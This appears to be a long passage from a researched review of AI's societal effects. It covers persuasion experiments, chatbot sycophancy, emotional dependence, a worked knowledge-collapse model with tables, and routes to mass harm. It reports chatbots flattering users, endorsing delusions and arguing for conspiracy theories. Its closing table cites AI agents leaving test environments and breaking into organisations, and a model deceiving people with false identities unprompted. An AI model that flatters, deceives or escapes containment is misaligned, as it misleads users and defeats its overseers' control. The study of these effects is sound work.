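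Training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably equally large differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after their initial training on text. A tenfold increase in computing power would be expected to add only about 1.6 points. The team also took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and had a second program choose the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. This raised its effect from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model. Persuasive AI is therefore not limited to the few companies that can afford the biggest systems.

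The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims passed an automated fact-check whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the newer GPT-4o, which was more persuasive than the older version, got only 62% of its claims right when told to use facts, against 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since one model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims.

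If so, a better model could avoid the trade-off. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, with 95.7% of them above the threshold for accuracy. This is one model at one moment, so it shows only that the trade-off isn't inevitable. The same work found that people were less persuaded when they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not had that effect in other experiments, which suggests that knowing a chatbot's purpose helps people more than knowing it is a machine.

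### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models from four companies against people with strong reasons to be persuasive. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals and then had a typed conversation, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. The table gives each group's average effect on opinion, compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

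| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching helped a little, though the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

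The AI out-persuaded champion debaters partly because it wrote more, and faster. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether people would do better face to face, or with listeners who already know and trust them.

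The AI also persuaded people to donate more. The researchers gave participants £1 and asked how much of it they would donate to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants who had heard more falsehoods were barely more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. Participants in the cognitive surrender experiments similarly accepted faulty answers uncritically, though they were consulting a tool rather than listening to a stranger argue a case. If listeners can't filter out false claims, the accuracy of persuasive AI depends on whoever builds and runs it.

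Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. However, the effect of a conversation in the final week of an election campaign doesn't need to last ten months, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last longer.

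These experiments show causation because they randomly assigned what each participant talked to. They measured the effect among people who had agreed, for pay, to join a study and hold a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Estimating the effect on a whole electorate would require multiplying the measured effect by the share of voters willing to have such a conversation, which is unknown and probably small.

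### Why chatbots agree with people

Sycophancy can arise without anyone trying to persuade users. It comes at least partly from the way companies train chatbots. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the company asks people to choose between pairs of its answers. It uses these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly with the reward model. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, made chatbots less toxic and better at following instructions. But if raters favor agreement even slightly more than they should, the reward model learns that preference, and training can make the chatbot routinely agree with users.

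Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 human preference judgements and found that raters were more likely to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2026). Choosing answers by their reward model scores tended to make sycophancy worse. Jiao and colleagues also argue, without new data, that because the raters are adults who judge each answer by itself, they reward comfort and never see whether a teenager who was comforted every time learned to cope alone.

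In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Rewarding user approval probably isn't the only cause of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

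A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is easier to spot when a user insists on a wrong date than when she asks for advice. If she writes that she thinks she behaved badly and the chatbot answers that she did what was right for her, it has flattered her by contradicting her. Myra Cheng and her colleagues call this social sycophancy. *When the market asks no price* describes one of their tests, in which models affirmed both sides of the same moral conflict in 48% of cases, and so gave neither side a real moral view.

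### What agreement does to judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. The team first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature.

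Cheng and colleagues calculated the approval rate only from answers that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such answers to 885 of the 3,027 general advice questions and took no explicit side on the rest. They report that the result holds when they also count implicit approval. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The comparison figure for humans is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be wrong.

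In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had set the chatbot either to endorse the user's behaviour or to disapprove of it. People who got the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger when people only imagined themselves in a quarrel. These people then wrote letters to the other person, and 50% of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

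People rated the agreeable chatbot's answers as higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return to it for similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed them. Telling people that the advice came from a machine lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they show the difference between flattery and criticism but not which of the two influenced people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng, did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Some of the earlier difference may therefore come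 from the critical chatbot, which gave people a reason to apologise that they would not otherwise have had. However, Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral answers as approval. If so, a neutral chatbot is already somewhat sycophantic, and comparing against it understates the effect of flattery.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest experiment on flattery. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and the chatbot users discussed personal dilemmas in twelve sessions over three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. That gap was about a third of a point smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51, against 5.70. Both effects are small (*d*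 of about 0.2), and the researchers had chosen topics on which flattery would do the most harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers found no difference in time spent with other people, in intellectual humility or in mood. So flattery can slightly shift whom people turn to, at least over three weeks, but there was no sign that people withdrew from others.

Flattery also affects beliefs about facts. *SWAY* (2026) cites work by Batista and Griffiths, among others, in which sycophantic answers made people more confident in what they already believed without bringing them closer to the truth.

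### Emotional dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and her colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

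Participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Most accounts of the study repeat this result, but it is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. Researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation, which had mixed effects. Voice looked better than text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Participants assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is worse than not using one.

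*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, sensibly distinguishes emotional reliance among some heavy users, which researchers have observed, from most wider warnings, which it treats as hypotheses to test.

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". This meant signs that a conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or take actions she would not have chosen. Examples included Claude confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting her, or writing complete messages to a partner that the user apparently sent unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, the potential to distort a user's picture of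 reality, appeared in roughly 1 conversation in 1,300. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they rose over time.

The figure is a share of conversations rather than people, and one person in a bad spell could account for dozens of them. It also measures only the potential for disempowerment, because the researchers saw transcripts and mostly could not see what users believed or did afterwards. But users rated conversations with more disempowerment potential more favourably than others. Cheng and colleagues found the same preference in the laboratory, and here it appeared among people who were not taking part in an experiment. Training a model on user approval would reinforce the kind of response that users preferred.

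### Delusions, and how many people a small rate covers

In 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and became convinced that he had made a world-changing discovery (Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, New York Times, 2025). He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He gave up the belief when he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which had not seen the earlier conversation and rated his chances of being right as close to zero.

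Moore and colleagues (2026) studied a group of such cases, analysing the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found high rates of sycophantic messages. Conversations went on for longer after the chatbot endorsed a delusion or attached grand significance to the user's ideas, according to *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on how AI-associated delusions develop. Because everyone in the sample had reported harm, the findings can't show how common such harm is. They also can't establish that endorsement prolonged the conversations, since a user whose delusion is deepening may both draw out more endorsement and keep talking. The logs do show how these conversations developed, and Brooks's case is hard to explain without some contribution from the chatbot.

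OpenAI itself is the main source for how often such problems occur. *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Even these small shares represent many people. With 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.07% is 840,000 people a week.

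The number doesn't mean that ChatGPT made 840,000 people ill. OpenAI counted signs in conversations, diagnosed no one, and warned that such rare events are hard to detect and measure. The calculation also assumes that a share estimated in 2025 still holds. Most importantly, the rate describes users' state, and it would be the same if all of ChatGPT's replies had been helpful. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, which is several times more than 0.07%, so people who were already ill could account for the whole figure. To find out how many were not, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow the same people from before they started. The weekly figure also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, since many of the same people may appear week after week.

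The figure does show how many people in a fragile state talk to ChatGPT. If, hypothetically, sycophantic replies made things worse for one in a hundred of them, that would be 8,400 people in one week, but no published study gives the real rate.

### Corrections, and persuasion outside experiments

The same abilities can make beliefs more accurate. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group that discussed something else, and the drop had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had thought that facts almost never changed such beliefs. Unlike a leaflet or a short news article,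 the chatbot could answer the particular claims each believer relied on.

People also learn from chatbots in ordinary use. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to a chatbot increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. People don't accept AI advice uncritically, either. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. This is somewhat reassuring, but the persuasion experiments suggest that people are much better at judging whether an argument sounds well supported than whether its facts are true.

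A chatbot will argue for conspiracy theories as readily as against them if instructed to. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a chatbot corrects false beliefs therefore depends on who runs the conversation and what they want from it, so this correction can't be counted as a general benefit of the technology.

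Outside experiments, the largest obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, and that it is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in a typed argument about policy without paying them. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but voters can delete the messages, and platforms can block accounts that don't verify their identity.

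This protection works best against strangers. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and the users start those conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies could gain considerable influence simply by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for. Flattery is even harder to avoid, because people choose it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, though they didn't think its advice was better than the others'.

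## How individual reliance could erode shared knowledge

A doctor who works through a hard case learns what is wrong with her patient and a little about the disease. If she discusses the case or writes it up, other doctors learn from it too. She makes the effort almost entirely for the patient's sake, since her own contribution to medical knowledge is far too small to improve the medicine she practises. If an AI accurately tells her what the patient has, she treats him better with less work, but other doctors don't learn what she would have shared.

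In economics, an externality is a benefit or cost that falls on other people and that the person causing it ignores. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents the model that Rodrik relies on, which is built around an externality. People in the model respond sensibly to good advice and don't suffer the loss of ability that some fear from the skill experiments, but together they can still end up knowing less. The paper is a theoretical working paper that has not been peer reviewed and contains no estimates from data.

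### The model in four equations

Each person has to get two things right. One is general, such as how a disease works. The other is specific to the context, such as what this patient's symptoms mean. Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge of either kind by its precision, which is high when errors are small. The payoff is the expected value of the decision minus the cost of the effort:

payoff = w₁·P(K) + w₂·P(K)·P(C) − eᵅ/α

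K is the precision of the community's general knowledge, C is the precision of one person's knowledge of her own case, and e is her effort. P turns a precision into the chance of being close enough to the truth. General and context-specific knowledge are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is good, because the second term multiplies their chances. For example, knowing a patient's symptoms has no value to a doctor who understands nothing about disease.

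Three sources of information about her own case add up: what she knows without trying (b), a private signal from her own effort (m·e), and the AI's advice (A):

C = b + m·e + A

She raises her effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings:

w₂·P(K)·m·P′(C) = e^(α−1)

P′(C) is how much slightly more precision raises a person's chance of being right. It shrinks as C grows, so better advice makes her own effort less rewarding, but more general knowledge makes it more rewarding. This equation leaves out the benefit to other people, which is the externality.

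The same effort also produces a thin public signal about the general question. One person's signal is negligible, but a community's signals together add n·e to the stock that the next generation inherits:

next K = 1 / (v + 1/(K + n·e))

The term v stands for how much the world changes between generations, as new diseases, laws or software appear. If v were zero, the stock could never fall. Knowledge collapse in this model therefore means that inherited knowledge goes out of date and too few people renew it, not that people forget it. The model fits fast-changing fields such as programming or infectious disease much better than geometry.

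| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| P(z) | Chance that an estimate of precision z is close enough: 2Φ(√z) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution | P(1) = 68%, P(2) = 84% |
| w₁, w₂ | Value of getting only the general part right; extra value of getting both right | 0 and 1 |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises | 1.2 |
| b | Precision about one's own case without effort | 1 |
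| m | Precision that a unit of effort adds about one's own case | 4 |
| A | Accuracy (precision) of the AI's advice | 0, then 1 |
| n | Precision that the community adds to general knowledge when everyone makes a unit of effort | 50 |
| v | Change in the world between generations | 0.2 |

### One path, generation by generation

The values in the table are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The example also simplifies in other ways. There is one community, general knowledge has no value by itself, and the AI arrives all at once, never improves and adds nothing to general knowledge. Solving the equations for each generation in turn gives this path:

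| Generation | General knowledge (K) | Effort (before AI = 100) | Right about the general part | Right about own case | Right about both | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.05 | 100 | 92% | 76% | 70% | 0.65 |
| 1st with AI | 3.05 | 8 | 92% | 85% | 78% | 0.78 |
| 2nd | 2.03 | 5 | 85% | 84% | 71% | 0.71 |
| 3rd | 1.56 | 4 | 79% | 84% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 4th | 1.29 | 3 | 74% | 84% | 63% | 0.63 |
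| 11th | 0.63 | 1 | 57% | 84% | 48% | 0.48 |
| 21st | 0.37 | under 1 | 46% | 84% | 39% | 0.39 |

The first generation makes better decisions, does a twelfth of the work, and still has all the general knowledge that its predecessors built up. The second generation inherits a third less of that knowledge. By the fourth, people are worse off than before AI existed, although the advice is as accurate as ever and anyone who refused it would do even worse. The stock of knowledge keeps falling slowly towards zero. In the 21st generation people still get the general part right almost half the time, so "collapse" suggests too sudden a change.

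### Why more accurate advice can leave people worse off

With less accurate AI, the same economy settles at a steady state, a level of knowledge that reproduces itself from one generation to the next. The outcome depends on the accuracy of the advice:

| AI accuracy (A) | Long-run general knowledge | Stock below which knowledge collapses | Right about both | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
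| 0 | 3.05 | 0.0002 | 70% | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 2.48 | 0.004 | 69% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 0.02 | 66% | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 57% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | any stock collapses | 0% | 0 |

In every row but the last, there are two stable outcomes. A community that starts above the tipping point in the third column ends up with the level of knowledge in the second, and a community that starts below it ends up with none. As AI improves, the higher stable level of knowledge falls and the tipping point rises, until the two meet at an AI accuracy of about 0.77. Above that accuracy, knowledge always collapses. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any values of the other quantities, provided that effort is elastic enough (people cut it sharply when its reward falls) and a knowledge-rich steady state exists to begin with.

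People are best off when AI accuracy is intermediate, because as accuracy rises, each further improvement in the advice changes fewer decisions, while each further loss of general knowledge makes more decisions worse. In the example, the best accuracy is around 0.3. At that level, people are right about both parts slightly less often than before AI, and are better off only because they put in less effort.

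Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator could raise long-run welfare by adding random noise to AI advice until its accuracy falls to the best level. If the stock of general knowledge has sunk below the tipping point, the regulator would first have to suppress the advice entirely while people rebuild the stock. The summary in MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes both phases as necessary, but in the paper, suppressing the advice is unnecessary when the stock is high enough. In the example, it wouldn't be needed even for the 21st generation, because that generation's stock of 0.37 is far above the tipping point of 0.004 that applies under a cap of 0.3.

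The case for the cap also depends on ranking policies by average payoff over an infinite future, which gives no weight to any finite number of generations. In the example, the first generation would receive a payoff of 0.69 instead of 0.78, and in medicine that would mean deliberately giving today's patients worse advice. Pooling human knowledge better, through forums, professional networks or open archives, avoids this drawback. In the model, this corresponds to a larger n, which always raises the long-run payoff. The protection is limited, though, because the highest accuracy a community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of its size.

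### Which assumptions carry the result

Whether a collapse trap exists depends on how strongly people respond to a weaker reward for learning. The trap requires an elasticity of effort above 4, an extreme response in which halving the reward would cut effort by more than fifteen-sixteenths. The central criticism in Kallel and El Louadi's *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) is that the trap depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured and which must differ between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to keep and face liability, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that years of compulsory medical training keep effort from falling below a minimum.

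However, Kallel and El Louadi go too far when they write that the same mathematics yields a "thriving commons" if effort is less elastic. Below an elasticity of 4, a community can't fall into the trap, but more accurate advice still lowers its stock of knowledge, and past a certain accuracy it also lowers the long-run payoff. The prediction of erosion therefore depends much less on elasticity than the prediction of collapse does. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether the erosion would be large enough to notice.

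The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in a generation is identical and that each generation vanishes when the next arrives. Real societies contain older people who have spent decades building up expertise and whose main work is passing it on. She compares them to the grandmothers who, on one account in evolutionary anthropology, helped to make long human lives and cultural transmission possible. AI doesn't discourage such people, because they were never working for the private reward that it replaces. In the equations, they would add a constant amount, s, to what the community contributes:

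next K = 1 / (v + 1/(K + n·e + s))

If s is above zero, the stock can't stay at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues had already proved this for another source of s, synthetic data, which AI systems produce without human learning. In the example with an accuracy of 1, if the old experts supply 2% of the general knowledge that the whole community contributed before AI, the decline stops at a stock of 0.83, where people get the general part right 64% of the time. If the experts supply about 9%, people end up as well off as they were before AI. These figures depend on the invented values, but they suggest that Robbins's objection matters beyond ruling out a stock of exactly zero.

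However, s may not stay constant. Experts begin as novices, so if AI takes over the routine work through which young people become skilled, the supply of experts will shrink as the present ones retire. A floor that depends on people who learned before AI could therefore hold for forty years and then fail. Robbins mentions Ide's research on this problem, the loss of tacit knowledge when firms automate entry-level tasks, as a reason to consider effects across generations.

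AI itself can also add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi's best example is AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are now available to every biologist. They also note that an assistant can help a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report, so that each hour of human effort adds more to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues address points of this kind in extensions to their model, arguing that AI can create real novelty where a machine can check the answer, as in games or formal proofs, but tends to recycle its own output where checking is slow or costly. They show that if synthetic data adds a fixed amount, more accurate advice still lowers general knowledge, though not to zero. They do not analyse AI whose discoveries increase with the accuracy of its advice, in which case general knowledge could rise.

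The assumption that advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge is the hardest to accept, at least for some uses. It holds for a doctor who must interpret a recommendation, or a programmer who must fit a fix into a larger system, but a patient who takes the right pill gets better without understanding it. When people can simply follow the advice, the payoff would fall much less than in the example, although the community would still know less.

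In other models, the loss occurs because the AI itself deteriorates. Acemoglu and colleagues hold the accuracy of AI advice constant, so Kallel and El Louadi are wrong to list declining AI quality among the original model's predictions. The decline they describe is closer to model collapse, the tendency of AI models to lose accuracy and variety when they train on the output of earlier models. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and colleagues (2026) let people choose between doing a task themselves, using AI and not doing it, and show how individually rational choices can lower everyone's welfare. The size of the loss depends on how much AI-generated material is used in later training.

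These results build on an older puzzle called Rogers' paradox. People can copy others with less effort than finding things out themselves, and copying spreads until the population is no better off than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that Collins and colleagues added an AI to this setting and found that the paradox remained unless people who had copied a wrong answer from the AI went back and learned for themselves. Agreement among these models isn't independent confirmation, since they all assume that AI depends on knowledge people produce.

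### What has happened on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, closely resembles the public signal in the model. Someone asks about a private problem, and the answer stays online for everyone. Kallel and El Louadi report that Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of questions had fallen by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Those comparisons justify attributing the fall to AI.

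The decline has since become almost total. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users posted 1,336,266 questions in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, 99.3% below the peak month of March 2014. AI can't account for all of this, because the yearly total had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022 and users had long complained of hostile moderation. Dror Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike and new rules on AI content disrupted the question counts in 2023.

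If AI answered only routine questions, little general knowledge would be lost, because the answers already exist. At first, AI seemed to follow this pattern, but novel questions on this site have since fallen too. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University analysed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*. Those figures imply roughly 43,000 novel questions a month, whereas the site now receives 1,442 questions of all kinds a month.

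This still doesn't show that programmers collectively know less. They may be working out the same problems in private chats and company wikis, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that no count from one public site can show whether knowledge has been lost or has moved elsewhere. Moving it would still do harm if the reasoning went into conversations that only an AI company can see, because the knowledge may survive inside the company's models while other programmers can no longer read, correct or build on it. Kallel and El Louadi also raise the possibility that people use the time they save to solve harder problems and share the results. That would refute the mechanism, but nobody has yet measured whether it happens.

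The evidence from Wikipedia is thinner. Lyu and colleagues, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, found that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. PPC Land reports that human traffic to the site fell 8% over a year, while total visits rose because automated programs were collecting its pages. A reader who gets the same facts from a chatbot does not directly reduce shared knowledge, but the loss would come later if fewer readers means fewer people who notice mistakes and become editors.

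### Whether AI makes people think alike

A community can also lose knowledge if its members all come to know the same things, even if each of them stays well informed. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in the essay experiment by Kosmyna and her colleagues, texts written with ChatGPT were much more alike than those written without it. They also cite work by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with a language model shifted people's opinions. Neither result shows a lasting narrowing of ideas. Essays on a set topic may be alike because the same program wrote much of the text, and the writers may still disagree as much as before.

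*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) explains why convergence could matter. It extends a theory of cultural evolution in which skills improve over generations because a few learners surpass the best of their teachers, so progress depends on the spread of results as well as the average. If AI improves weak work and pulls unusual work towards the middle, the average can rise while the exceptional cases that drive progress become rarer. This argument comes from a model, and whether AI narrows the spread in fields where people make discoveries is an open empirical question.

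Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, examine what happens when an AI learns from people's beliefs and people then learn from the AI. Each person starts with one independent, noisy estimate of some fact. The best possible answer is the plain average of all the estimates. Instead, people repeatedly average the views of those they listen to, who mostly belong to their own group, together with the AI's current answer:

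next AI answer = ρ × current AI answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model a society in which everyone eventually agrees. The learning gap is the distance between that consensus and the best possible answer. Even without AI, a majority that talks mainly to itself has too much influence on the result. An AI that updates quickly (one with a low ρ) picks up this bias and returns it to everyone as though it were new information. The researchers prove that when updating is faster than a certain threshold, no range of training weights improves learning across all the levels of segregation and AI use they consider, whereas slower updating leaves some weights that do. The levels of segregation they consider include extreme ones, and a fast AI can still help a particular society if its makers know how that society is structured.

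If the majority is three times as large as the minority, giving the majority more than 90% of the weight in an AI's training data makes learning worse than having no AI, however segregated the society is. Favouring the minority helps when segregation is moderate, but can overcorrect when it is low or high.

If each topic has its own AI system, trained only on the community with first-hand information about that topic, people learn more about every topic than they would without AI. Replacing these systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. Part of the local systems' advantage comes from the assumptions that each one trains only on information from people who know its subject and has the most influence among them. In practice, someone would have to decide who those people are.

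## How AI could cause mass physical harm

Supporters of the catastrophe framing fear events that could kill thousands or millions of people, whereas the loss of shared knowledge in Acemoglu's model takes generations and kills nobody directly. They describe three main routes to such events. First, someone could use AI to help make a biological or chemical weapon. Second, someone could use it to attack the computer systems that keep hospitals, power or payments running. Third, AI agents could act against people's wishes and prevent people from correcting them.

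Outside war, investigators had not attributed any known mass-casualty event to AI by any of these routes as of late November 2026, but some of the conditions for each route already exist. In war, people already use AI to help choose targets. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes an account linked to Iran that used Claude to develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces.

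| Route | Observed in the world | Shown only in tests | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapon | Groups that want to kill on a vast scale; scientists using AI for work that could support weapons | Models outscoring virologists on troubleshooting questions; novices getting somewhat further in a laboratory | A novice who completes and releases a weapon because of AI |
| Cyberattack | Criminals' agents that find weaknesses and break in unaided | An agent under evaluation entering a national health database | An AI attack that stops power or payments for days, and deaths on a large scale |
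| Loss of control | Agents leaving their test environments and breaking into real organisations | A model deceiving people with false identities, unprompted | Agents that people can't shut down, with the means to kill many people |

### Biological and chemical weapons

A biological attack requires the intent to kill many people, a workable plan, materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the pathogen. People who have the motive rarely have the expertise and resources, which helps to explain why successful attacks are so rare, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will supply the missing ability, as does Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Chemical attacks have similar requirements, but a chemical doesn't spread from one victim to the next, and the published trials concern biology.

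AI systems already do well on written tests of planning lab work. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them, which virologists usually learn in the lab. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. But biology novices who took the test with a chatbot's help scored only 28%. Either they used weaker models or they failed to get good answers from them.

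The sceptical argument about this route is partly arithmetic. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has less than a 1% chance of success. She argues that AI mainly helps with research, planning and sourcing, while the remaining steps are physical. If AI raised two of the seven steps to 90%, the project would still succeed less than 3% of the time. But a smaller improvement across all seven steps, to 80% each, would give a 21% chance. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of retrying a failed step.

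*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of what novices can do in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and randomly gave people either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

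Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 69% against 55%, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single chatbot.

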